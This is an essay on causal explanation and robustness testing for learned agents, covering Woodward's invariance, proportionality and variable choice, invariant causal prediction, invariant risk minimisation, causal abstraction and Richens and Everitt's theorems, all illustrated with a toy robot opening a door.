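### Invariance without laws

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, holds that an explanation must cite an invariant generalisation, which is one that would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. Many other philosophers have held that an explanation must cite a law of nature, which they take to be universal and free of exceptions. On their view, a rule about one make of door would explain nothing. Hooke's law has exceptions but is invariant in Woodward's sense. It gives the force a spring exerts as F =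 −kX, where X is the spring's extension and k is a constant for that spring. The law fails if someone stretches the spring too far, heats it strongly or cuts it with shears. For modest extensions it still gives the change in force that would follow a change in extension, and for Woodward that is enough to explain why the spring pulls as hard as it does.

A relation's invariance range is the set of interventions and background conditions under which it keeps holding. Stability under background changes is a weak test on its own, because every generalisation is stable under some of them. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. It would have held wherever Mars was and whoever led China, but putting a penny into the pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime. Similarly, the rule "if the lamp is lit, pressing will open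 the door" can hold after changes to the paint, floor and door handle, but it fails once somebody sets the lamp by hand. Testing a robot in fifty differently decorated rooms measures this kind of stability, and a robot that follows the lamp could pass in all fifty.

Above this minimum, invariance comes in degrees. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined someone measuring how a car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal on a flat, dry road. The result lets a driver choose a speed, so it has some explanatory value. But a slope, a headwind, different fuel or clean spark plugs would change the relationship. The engineering principles behind the engine hold under all these changes.

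The comparison is easy here because any change that upsets the engineering principles also upsets the pedal rule, while some changes upset only the pedal rule. When neither range contains the other, as is often the case, Woodward asks which changes matter most in the field concerned. Economists, for instance, want their generalisations to hold when prices or people's knowledge change, and care little that these generalisations would fail if people had brain surgery. For a robot, the changes that matter most are presumably those it will meet in use and those that would make its mistakes serious.

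### Explanatory depth

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use these differences to say what makes one explanation deeper than another. The deeper explanation shows more of what the outcome depends on, so it can be used to answer more what-if questions about that outcome. They list seven ways one generalisation can be more invariant than another, including being more accurate over the same range of changes, holding over a wider range, and being less sensitive to how a change comes about. For example, the rule that a plant's height increases in proportion to the water it receives fails if all the season's water arrives on the last day. A rule that took the water week by week would do better.

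Perhaps the most fundamental improvement, in their view, is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height from which an object falls to the time it takes, h = 4.9t² in metres and seconds. It holds near the earth's surface but gives the wrong time on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they show how the time would change if either were different. They also explain why Galileo's law holds on earth.

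Depth in this sense differs from scope, which is the number of systems a generalisation covers. Joining Galileo's law to a law about gases produces a statement with more scope, but it explains nothing more about falling objects. Likewise, a robot that opens a thousand kinds of door at 24 volts has wide scope, but it may have no better grasp of what opening any one of them depends on than a robot trained on a single door.

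### Three robots and a motor

Suppose that the door's motor runs at any supply voltage from 20 to 28 volts and stalls outside that range. In training, the voltage stayed between 23 and 25. The robot now has a voltmeter, and it gains or loses a point for pressing as before, depending on whether the motor would run. Three different robots could come out of this training:

- The narrow robot presses only between 23 and 25 volts.
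- The voltage-blind robot presses at every voltage.
- The full-range robot presses from 20 to 28 volts and predicts that at 18 volts the door would stay shut.

The table shows their average reward per episode when every voltage in the tested range is equally likely.

| Voltages tested | Narrow robot | Voltage-blind robot | Full-range robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 to 25 (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 to 28 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
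| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |

A tester cannot tell the three robots apart under the training conditions. The voltage-blind robot does better than the narrow one over the range from 20 to 28 volts but worse over the range from 16 to 32, so their ranking depends on the range tested. A single test at 18 volts would also mislead, because the narrow and full-range robots both leave the button alone. The narrow robot would also leave it alone at 21 volts, where pressing it would open the door.

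The voltage-blind robot relies on the relation "pressing opens the door", which is stable as long as the voltage stays between 20 and 28. The full-range robot has made the voltage one of its variables, as Newton did with the mass of the planet. (It also describes the power more finely than as on or off, a choice that raises questions of its own.)

### Is knowing the limits part of understanding?

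On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, the full-range robot has the deeper grasp. Only this robot can answer the what-if question "What would happen to the door at 18 volts?" correctly and for the right reason. This knowledge is also useful, because a robot that predicts failure can call a technician instead of pressing repeatedly.

Woodward also gives a reason not to require an agent to know every limit of the relationships it understands, a standard that hardly any person would meet. Nineteenth-century physicists explained electrical phenomena with Maxwell's equations without knowing that these equations break down at the scales where quantum effects matter. They needed to know that a phenomenon fell within the equations' range, but not where that range ended. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) makes the same point about plants. A rule relating water and fertiliser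 to height explains the height of an ordinary plant, even though the rule fails if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C and nobody could list everything else that would make it fail.

A bare limit doesn't explain much either. General relativity probably fails below a tiny distance called the Planck length. Woodward argues that adding the words "above the Planck length" to its equations would not improve its explanation of why starlight bends near the sun, because we still wouldn't know what happens below that length. Similarly, a robot with a built-in instruction to distrust its predictions outside 20 to 28 volts still doesn't know whether the door would stay shut, open slowly or jam halfway at 18 volts.

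It seems best to give credit for each correct prediction beyond the limit and to treat a warning without a prediction as a separate, practical skill. It is reasonable to require some sensitivity to the limits, though not complete knowledge of them. The robot that cannot detect voltage is right to press at 21 volts, but it would also have pressed at 18, when the motor would not run, so its success does not depend on having information that the motor would run.

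### Objections about thresholds and laws

Some relations do not hold over any range of the required kind. For example, setting the lamp by hand never changes whether pressing would open the door, so a robot that treats the lamp as a guide to the power has not grasped even a narrow causal relation between them. This partly answers the objection that understanding would be too easy to attain because every policy that works at all works over some range.

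Hitchcock and Woodward also require an explanatory relation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, which excludes relations that hold only at scattered points. Their example is a distorted version of Galileo's law that gives the right time of fall from a few chosen heights and the wrong time from every height in between. They compare it to a broken watch, which is right twice a day. The requirement also rules out a robot that has memorised what to do at 23, 24 and 25 volts but chooses at random at 23.5.

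The narrow robot still meets these conditions, and it is reasonable to accept that. It has a shallow grasp of the door across a two-volt range. How wide the range must be to count as "understanding" without qualification depends on the purpose. Two volts is too narrow for a building where the supply varies between 21 and 27 volts.

Another objection is that invariance needs laws after all. To call a relation invariant is to say what would happen under interventions that may never take place, and something has to make such statements true. Stathis Psillos and other philosophers think that laws of nature must do this. Interventionists have mostly declined to offer a metaphysical foundation for these statements. One reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that ordinary science supplies all the explanation needed. A dropped bottle would fall because of gravity, and an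 engineer can likewise explain from the motor's design why it would stall at 18 volts.

Woodward adds that standard examples of laws, such as Maxwell's equations, also have limits. He thinks they differ from Hooke's law in degree, in how many systems they cover and how many changes they hold under. His reply shows that a generalisation can explain even if it has exceptions, but it does not establish what makes what-if statements true. A tester does not need to resolve that question, because both sides agree that the door would stay shut at 18 volts.

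### How many trials support a range?

Suppose that a robot makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Sixty trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the failure rate is under 5% (the exact bound is 4.9%). If one trial fails, the tester needs about 93 trials in all to support the same claim.

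The bound applies only to the conditions from which the tester drew the trials. Sixty successes between 23 and 25 volts are no evidence about 21 volts unless the tester has another reason to think the motor and the robot work the same way there. Even sixty trials spread at random from 20 to 28 volts bound only the average failure rate across that range. If the robot always fails within one band a tenth of a volt wide and succeeds everywhere else, it fails in 1.25% of trials and has a 47% chance of passing all sixty. To support "under 5%" in each of four two-volt bands, the tester needs about sixty trials without a failure per band, or 86 per band for 95% confidence in all four claims together. The trials must also be independent, and sixty presses on one warm afternoon share any unusual conditions of that afternoon.

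Knowledge of the mechanism can reduce this work. If an engineer knows that a motor that runs at 20 and 28 volts will run at every voltage in between, they can learn a lot about the motor from a few trials near each end. The robot's policy needs separate evidence, because a trained network may work at both ends of a range and fail in between.

Testing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when several factors change together. Suppose that cold grease makes the motor harder to turn, so that below 0°C it needs at least 23 volts. A tester starts at 24 volts and 20°C and lowers the voltage to 21, then restores it and lowers the temperature to −10°C. The door opens both times. A robot that presses whenever the voltage is between 20 and 28 passes both tests, but at 21 volts and −10°C, which the tester never tried, it would press and the door would stay shut.

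With ten factors that each have two settings, changing one at a time takes 11 conditions, while there are 1,024 combinations. A tester doesn't always need all of them, because six well-chosen conditions can include every pair of settings from different factors, though they can miss a failure that requires three particular settings. Randomly sampling all the factors together also works if the bad combination isn't rare. If temperatures are spread evenly from −10 to 40°C and supply voltages from 20 to 28 V, the combination of cold and a weak supply makes up 7.5% of conditions, and sixty random trials have a 99% chance of including it at least once.

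### Finding causes by looking for what stays the same

A tester uses invariance to check a relation that an agent has already learned. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have also used it to find causal relations in data. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that a target variable depends on its direct causes in the same way whatever happens to the other variables. They need data from several environments, such as ordinary operation and a period when someone was interfering, but they don't need to know what the interference was. The method, called invariant causal prediction, has four steps:

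1. List every possible set of candidate causes, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the target depends on it in the same way in all environments. In a linear model, this means checking whether one set of coefficients leaves errors with the same distribution everywhere.
3. Discard the sets that fail.
4. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

In the door example, suppose that in one month the power is on in 60% of episodes, the lamp is right in 95%, and the robot presses at random half the time. The next month, the power is on in 80% of episodes, the robot presses at random 70% of the time, and a technician sets the lamp at random. The table gives the probability that the door opens.

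| Set of variables | Case compared | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All episodes | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Power | On | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Button | Pressed | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Lamp | Lit | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Power, lamp | On, lit | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Button, lamp | Pressed, lit | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Power, button | On, pressed | 1 | 1 |
| All three | On, pressed, lit | 1 | 1 |

Only the last two sets pass. They have the power and the button in common, so the method identifies those two as causes and leaves out the lamp. If the technician's work on the lamp had been the only change between the two months, the door would have opened in 30% of episodes in each. The empty set would then have passed too, and the method would have identified no causes.

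This caution gives the method its guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes survives with at least 95% probability, and whenever it survives, it includes every variable the method reports. The guarantee requires that nobody interferes with the target, for instance by wedging the door shut, and the basic version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and its candidate causes. Peters and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which biologists had switched off individual yeast genes.

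The number of sets doubles with each extra variable, and somebody has to supply the variables. Both make the method impractical for camera images, where the inputs are pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues therefore try to learn the variables as well in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). In their opening example, a network classifies photographs of cows and camels by the landscape, because most of the cows in its training data stood on grass. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another, the difference shows that the landscape is an unreliable guide. The common practice of shuffling the two collections together destroys this evidence.

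A small example shows what they look for. Let X₁ cause Y and let Y cause X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ², Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one where it is 20. So an ordinary learner relies almost entirely on X₂, the effect of Y, much as the driving network relied on the brake light. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the learner's error is enormous. If the learner uses X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in both environments.

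Invariant risk minimisation searches for a representation of the inputs on which one and the same final predictor is the best possible in every training environment. Since this is hard to compute, the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. It multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how fast the error in each environment would change if w moved. A non-zero slope means that some rescaling would suit that environment better. For a prediction aX₁ + bX₂ in the example, the penalty is zero when

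σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

With one environment, the solutions form a curve that includes the ordinary learner's. Adding a second environment with a different σ² leaves only two solutions, a = 0 and a = 1, both with b = 0. Of these, a = 1 is the causal answer and has the lower training error.

The method has been less dependable on harder problems. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the original guarantee covers linear models whose training environments are sufficiently diverse. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that even linear models can fail when there are too few environments for the number of misleading features. With nonlinear models, the method can fail badly unless the new conditions resemble the training conditions, although it was meant to work when they differ. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021)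 finds that the practical version can miss the intended invariance on very simple problems and do worse in new environments than ordinary training.

More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. If the lamp is right in 95% of episodes in every training building, its relation to the power is invariant across the buildings, so neither method has a basis for rejecting it. Whoever collects the data has to include a building where the lamp is less reliable.

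*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the idea to data without labels. There is then no target to predict, so invariance has to be a property of the inputs alone. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned against one version of this, in which a learner keeps only features with the same distribution in every environment. In their example, that learner would discard X₁, the true cause, because its variance differs between environments.

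## In which variables should the claim be stated?

One of the robots at the door measures the power supply in volts, while another detects only whether the power is on. A tester can describe the door in either way, and the choice can change what the tester concludes a robot understands.

### One robot at four levels

Suppose a robot reads a voltmeter through its camera and opens a door to fetch a parcel from the other side. The table lists four interventions, each on a different kind of variable.

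| Variables | Intervention | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Someone dims the whole camera image by a tenth | Misreads the meter and stays still at 24 volts |
| Joint torques (turning forces) | Someone straps a weight to the robot's hand | Applies the usual torques, so its hand sags and misses the button |
| Objects | Someone cuts the power | Leaves the button alone |
| Goals | Someone moves the parcel to the robot's side of the door | Opens the door and goes through anyway |

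This robot has a good understanding of how power, button and door are related, but a poor understanding of how torques move a loaded hand and why an open door is useful. Two engineers could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether the robot "understands the door", because each has different variables in mind.

Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, notes that many methods of causal inference and many theories of causation yield different conclusions about the same system depending on which variables a researcher uses. He assumes that some choices of variables are better than others and looks for criteria for choosing well.

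### Proportionality

A pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. One could say that the peck happened because the target was scarlet, or because it was red. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, who introduced the example, prefers "red". He thinks a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring the effect about and no more specific than that.

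*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018) gives Yablo's exact test for proportionality. A property C is proportional to an effect if the effect would not have occurred had something more general been present without C, and would still have occurred had C been present in some other specific form. Red passes, because the pigeon would have ignored a coloured target that was not red and would have pecked at a crimson one. Scarlet is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red, and "coloured" is too general, because it would not have pecked at a blue target. For the door, "the supply was at 24 volts" is like "scarlet", and "the supply was between 20 and 28 volts" is like "red".

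Christian List and Peter Menzies treat proportionality as necessary for a causal claim to be true, but Woodward does not. Changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking, so scarlet meets his minimal condition for being a cause. However, saying that scarlet caused the pecking leaves out that other reds would have worked too. Such omissions vary in degree, unlike truth, so Woodward uses proportionality to rank claims that are already true.

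He also had to revise his own version of the criterion. In 2010 he asked that different states of the cause go with different states of the effect. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober then described a quantity Y that depends on X but is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. Setting X to 3 can surely cause Y to be 6, and nothing is wrong with an explanation that cites that cause. Under the revised version, one first fixes the effect and then, other things being equal, should prefer the true causal claims about it that more fully represent what it depends on.

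This version of the criterion permits coarse variables but does not require them. A list of every shade, with a rule for which ones make the pigeon peck, describes the dependence as completely as "red" does.

### When finer detail stops mattering

A claim can use coarse variables instead of fine ones when the fine ones meet a condition Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. Some interventions on the coarse variables change the effect, and so do some interventions on the fine ones, but once the coarse variables are fixed, any further change in the fine ones that is consistent with those values makes no difference. For example, the exact voltage matters to whether the door opens, since 18 volts will not open it and 24 will, but it no longer matters given that the supply is between 20 and 28 volts.

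Once a gas's temperature and other large-scale quantities are fixed, the positions and speeds of its individual molecules make no difference to its large-scale behaviour, except in a negligible set of arrangements. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff remark that if such detail always mattered, modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks. In other cases such detail is only partly irrelevant. Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about the brain affect much of human behaviour even when the psychological facts are fixed, in which case an explanation that uses both is better. *Autonomy generalised* extends his definition to cases where only some of the finer details matter.

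Which differences are irrelevant depends on the effect. Suppose the door opens faster at higher voltages. The difference between 20 and 28 volts is then irrelevant to whether the door opens, but relevant to whether a robot can get through before a trolley arrives.

In 2010 Woodward also distinguished causes by their specificity. A cause is specific in this sense if it has many settings that produce many different states of the effect. A radio's tuning dial is highly specific because each position brings in a different station, while the on-off switch only turns the sound on or off. Woodward also uses the word for a cause that has only one kind of effect, as when biologists say that an enzyme is specific to one substance. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) builds on work by Paul Griffiths and colleagues to develop measures of both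 proportionality and specificity.

One way to measure specificity is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose that a tester sets the supply at random to one of eight voltages, 14, 16 and so on up to 28, and presses the button each time. The door opens at five of them. Knowing the voltage then provides this much information about whether the door opens:

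−(5/8) log₂(5/8) − (3/8) log₂(3/8) ≈ 0.95 bits

The voltage provides 2.41 bits about the door's speed, which is different at each of the five working voltages and zero at the other three. A coarse variable that records only whether the supply is between 20 and 28 volts provides 0.95 bits about each effect. This is all the information there is about whether the door opens, but only about 40% of the information about its speed.

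### Franklin-Hall's objection

Proportionality ranks variables that somebody has already proposed. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that interventionists allow far too many candidate variables, because they accept anything that can take at least two values. She describes a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the two values match the two outcomes exactly, just as red and not-red do. Woodward's (2010) criterion therefore gave no reason to prefer the red/not-red variable. She argues that one can find an equally fine-grained variable for any event that has a cause.

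Requiring a variable to cover every way in which the effect might come about would exclude the scarlet-cyan variable, but the requirement is too strong. A pigeon may also peck if someone offers it food, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum, so the best variable would have one value for "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and another for "none of these". By the same standard, an ecologist should explain a shortage of rabbits by a single factor that lumps foxes together with floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes, rather than by a boom in foxes. Ecologists don't offer such explanations, which tell us very little about what happened to the rabbits.

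Franklin-Hall also considers requiring stability, since a lumped cause depends on more background conditions than a simple one. For instance, a red target works only in the light, and food may work only if the air carries its smell. But a theorist can write these conditions into the variable too, until no change in the background could disrupt the relation. The resulting variable would satisfy every criterion but be even less informative.

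She outlines two possible solutions. One is to allow only variables that correspond to natural properties, but a philosopher who identifies those properties from scientific practice has merely copied that practice. The other is to appeal to human interests, as John Campbell does when he prefers variables that people can already manipulate.

In reply, Woodward applies his revised criterion to the scarlet-cyan variable. Compared with red, this variable omits what the pigeon would do when shown crimson or green. Against the lumped cause, he distinguishes separate variables from different values of one variable. A target cannot be both red all over and green all over, so red and green can be values of a single variable. But someone can tickle a pigeon while it looks at either colour, so colour and tickling are distinct variables, and combining them loses information. A blindfold stops the red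 target from working but not the tickling, and a graph can show this difference only if each cause has its own arrow. The same reasoning seems to count against writing the background conditions into the variable, because the lighting and the target's colour can also change independently.

The argument also applies to the door. Suppose the door also has an emergency handle. A robot whose model contains only the variable "something that opens the door is happening" may predict perfectly whether the door will open until somebody cuts the power cable. It cannot work out that the button will then fail and the handle will still work.

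Other philosophers have proposed different limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens removes from an explanation every detail that is not needed to derive the event. He then faces the same problem, since a rock and a sonic boom can both shatter a bottle. He refuses to combine them because the two processes are too dissimilar in fundamental physics. *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard 2020) defends interventionism and argues that moderately abstract explanations strike the right balance between specificity and generality.

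Woodward's reply answers the particular examples better than the general complaint. He gives no complete account of when one may combine variables. He also no longer tries to show that coarse explanations are superior to those of fundamental physics, only that they are no worse when the finer detail is conditionally irrelevant. His criteria apply to explanations that someone can actually produce. Richard Feynman had helped create the theory that governs electrons, yet he said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, because nobody could yet derive it. The rest of the complaint is manageable for a robot test. The task supplies the effect, such as an open door, and testers can use the criteria to compare the variables they propose, though the criteria cannot guarantee that any of those variables is a good one.

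### When a coarse variable has no single effect

Suppose the building's control panel shows the power as "on" whenever the supply is above 15 volts. During training, pressing the button while the panel showed "on" always opened the door. Now somebody asks what would happen if a technician turned the power on. With a 24-volt supply, the door opens when the robot presses the button, but with an 18-volt battery the motor stalls. Both count as do(on), so the question has no single answer. If technicians chose voltages at random between 15 and 32, pressing would open the door 8/17 of the time, or 47%, but this figure depends on how they choose voltages as well as on the door.

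Spirtes and Scheines analyse the same problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using an invented medical example. In their example, total cholesterol is made up of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A medium total can come from either of two mixtures with very different risks. The shares in the third column follow from their figures.

| HDL and LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
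|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| HDL high, LDL low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| HDL low, LDL high | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| Both high | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Among people who happen to have medium cholesterol, the risk is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 ≈ 0.61. But a drug that brings everyone to a medium total might produce a risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which component it changes. The risk in the whole population is 0.48, so the drug could greatly lower or raise it.

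A randomised trial of one drug would not reveal the problem, because it would give one clear result and no sign that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines recommend reporting the whole range of possible effects, weighting them by how likely each mixture is, or answering "can't tell".

They also change the figures so that both mixtures carry a heart disease risk of 0.3. Setting the total to medium then has a single effect on heart disease. It still has no single effect on another disease in their example, whose probability depends on HDL alone and is either 0.2 or 0.9. As Dong (2022) argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, an intervention is well defined or ambiguous only relative to the effect that interests the researcher.

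Dong does not conclude that researchers should always use the finest variables available. Coarse ones are easier to measure and reveal patterns that cover more cases, so some ambiguity may be worth accepting. When a variable is too ambiguous, the researcher has to replace it with its components. Holding HDL fixed while changing total cholesterol does not help, because that amounts to changing LDL.

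Ambiguous variables can make a robot look worse or better than it is. A tester who relies on the control panel will mark the full-range robot wrong for not pressing the button at 18 volts, although pressing it would have done nothing. If the tester always uses a 24-volt supply to turn the power on, the robot that ignores voltage will get a perfect score.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes precise when a coarse causal model is faithful to a fine one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start with a fine model L and a coarse model H. A map τ (tau) turns states of the fine model into states of the coarse one, and a second map ω (omega) does the same for interventions. Let Run(Lᵢ) be the state that the fine model reaches after intervention i. The coarse model is faithful if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

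τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Intervening in the fine model, running it and translating the result must give the same coarse state as translating the intervention first and then running the coarse model. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017 under the name "exact transformation".

The table applies it to the door, with the button pressed throughout. It compares two ways of translating voltages into "on" and "off".

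| Voltage set | Door | Coarse state if "on" means 20 to 28 volts | Coarse state if "on" means above 15 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Shut | Off, shut | Off, shut |
| 18 | Shut | Off, shut | On, shut |
| 24 | Open | On, open | On, open |
| 30 | Shut | Off, shut | On, shut |

In the third column, a coarse model with the rule "if the button is pressed, the door opens exactly when the power is on" gives the right result in every row. No rule can do this in the last column, because the door would have to be both open and shut when the power is on. The 20-to-28 translation succeeds because the differences it ignores are conditionally irrelevant to the door's opening. If the model also included the door's speed, this translation would fail too.

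Geiger and colleagues base a stricter version, called constructive abstraction, on 2019 work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. It sorts the fine variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, and may leave some out. Geiger and colleagues also allow researchers to recode the fine variables beforehand, as long as the recoding loses no information. Recoding makes the condition usable on trained networks, which rarely have one part for each human concept.

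Geiger and colleagues illustrate recoding with a circuit that receives two pairs of symbols and decides whether the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. One description has a variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. A different description keeps the first variable but replaces the second with the final answer. The values in either description determine the values in the other, but setting a single variable in the first may correspond to replacing several rules at once in the second. Which description seems natural therefore depends on which operations count as simple interventions. Geiger and colleagues leave open how much recoding to allow. If researchers may recode without limit, they risk finding almost any computation in almost any system.

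### Whose variables count?

An agent may track a variable that people have no word for. Cold grease raises the minimum voltage the motor needs from 20 volts to 23, so a robot might learn to respond to the supply voltage minus the minimum at the current temperature. With a 21-volt supply, the difference is 1 volt on a warm day and negative 2 volts on a freezing one, so the robot presses the button only on the warm day. A tester who records only that the power is on will think the robot is inconsistent, but the tester's variable is ambiguous because turning the power on has different effects at different temperatures.

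A robot with language may instead use our word but apply it to different cases. If it uses "on" for any supply above 15 volts, it will agree with an engineer at 12 and 24 volts and disagree at 18 and 30. Ordinary conversation about the door might never reveal the difference.

There are good reasons to judge an agent by the task's variables. The people who install the robot care whether the door opens, and they have to instruct it and predict its behaviour in words they already use. Common variables also let testers compare robots that work differently inside. Most importantly, an agent judged only by its own variables could never be wrong. Suppose a robot presses the button at any voltage from 19 to 28. We can say that it understands when the power is on but makes mistakes between 19 and 20 volts, or that it perfectly understands another variable, which starts at 19. The second description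 fits its behaviour better, but it counts every mistake as a success.

Geiger and colleagues discuss the same choice for a network that almost carries out a simple computation. Some more complicated computation will match the network exactly, including its errors. They suggest that to say a system misrepresents something, we may have to prefer a description that fits it less well. This may be reasonable if the simpler description predicts more, or if the system tends to correct the errors. For example, if a robot presses at 19.5 volts, finds the door shut and stops pressing at that voltage, we have grounds to call the first attempt a mistake.

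But the tester's variables may be worse than the agent's. Dong imagines researchers in the 1950s who did not know that total cholesterol had components and could not see why their studies disagreed. An agent that responded to LDL and HDL separately would have been right to contradict their charts. Testers' variables also depend on their equipment. *A model-based approach to the problem of variable choice* argues that scientists should justify their choices by the measurements, data and modelling techniques available to them. A tester without a thermometer, for example, cannot measure the robot's margin. The agent's own variables are also better for predicting what it will do next. The errors of the robot that follows the lamp look random to a tester who records only the power and the door, but a tester who also records the lamp can predict them all.

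The choice of variables should depend on what the claim is about. If it is about what the robot does, the task should determine the effect, and the tester should use interventions that each have a single result for that effect. It then doesn't matter whether the robot tracks volts, the margin or something nobody has named. If the claim is about what the robot represents, it should be stated in the robot's own variables, which causal abstraction can relate to the task's. A variable is not a shortcut merely because it is unfamiliar. As long as the supply stays at or below 28 volts, pressing the button opens the door whenever the margin is zero or more, whether someone got it there by raising the voltage or by warming the grease. Relying on the lamp would be a shortcut, because lighting it by hand does nothing for the motor.

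For a claim about what the robot can answer or explain, the robot and its users must mean the same thing by the words they use, and the tester should ask about cases where the possible meanings give different answers. If the supply is at 18 volts and the robot reports that the power is "on", an engineer who takes "on" to mean 20 to 28 volts may look for a fault in a working motor.

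## Does reliable performance under change prove that an agent has a causal model?

A robot that chose well after every change anyone could make to the lamp and the power would pass all the tests described so far. The claim that such a robot must have a causal model of the door still needs proof, because a trained system might choose well in some other way.

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published an early attempt at such a proof, the good regulator theorem, in 1970. The theorem shows that at least one optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and this response could be the same in every state. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that this is much weaker than what people often take the theorem to mean, which is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. In a building where the power never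 fails, a robot that always presses the button controls the door perfectly, yet its policy contains no information about what the door depends on. Richens and Everitt avoid this problem by considering agents that do well under a wide range of changes.

### The setting and the three theorems

The agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. The environment has a causal model, but neither the agent nor the person testing it is given that model. The tester knows the rule that determines the payoff and the list of variables, which must include all common causes. The theorems assume that the decision affects the payoff without first changing the environment, as when a classifier labels a photograph without altering it. They also require that no single decision is best in every state of the environment, since an agent could do well by always making that decision, without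 learning anything.

The door fits this setting if we treat the payoff as depending only on the press and the power, with the robot gaining or losing a point for pressing as before. If the door's opening counted as a variable in the environment, the robot's decision would affect the payoff through that variable, and the theorems would not apply.

The agent has to cope with local interventions, such as forcing the lamp dark or reversing it. Someone may intervene on any variable that influences the payoff, whether or not the agent can observe it, and may hide some of the agent's usual observations. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told what the intervention is and must choose well without practising in the new conditions. An agent that copes with secret changes could cope with announced ones by ignoring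 the announcements, so it must also know whatever coping with announced changes requires.

Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about this setting:

1. If the agent chooses as well as possible after every such intervention, its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the payoff.
2. If its regret never exceeds some small amount δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model. The error in each probability grows in proportion to δ.
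3. Conversely, anyone with the correct causal model can work out the best policy after any of these interventions, even for a different payoff. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

The first two theorems hold for "almost all" environments, meaning that an environment drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. One exception would be an environment with a variable that changes only the spread of the payoff, not its average. The variable would not affect the agent's choices, so it could not be recovered from them.

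The lamp-follower does not meet the conditions, because its regret is 0.90 when it hears that the lamp works in reverse.

### Reading a causal model off the robot's choices

Suppose that a tester knows the payoffs but not how often the power is on. The tester masks the lamp, so that the robot can't see it, and announces that a technician will cut the power with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The power will then be on with probability P(on) × (1 − q). Pressing pays on average only while this is above one half. A robot that always makes the better choice stops pressing at q = 1/6, and the tester can calculate

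P(on) = 0.5 / (1 − 1/6) = 0.6

The robot has only two actions, pressing or not pressing, but the tester can infer a probability they never measured from the point at which it switches between them. The same method recovers the rest of the causal model. In the table, q is the probability of the intervention in the first column, and the second column describes what happens otherwise.

| With probability q | Otherwise | What the robot sees | Where it switches | What this reveals |
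|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, lamp held lit | Lamp held lit | Nothing | q = 1/6 | P(on given do(lamp lit)) = 0.60 |
| Power cut, lamp held dark | Lamp held dark | Nothing | q = 1/6 | P(on given do(lamp dark)) = 0.60 |
| Power cut, lamp lit by hand | Power held on, lamp left alone | Lamp lit | q = 0.487 | P(lamp lit given do(power on)) = 0.95 |
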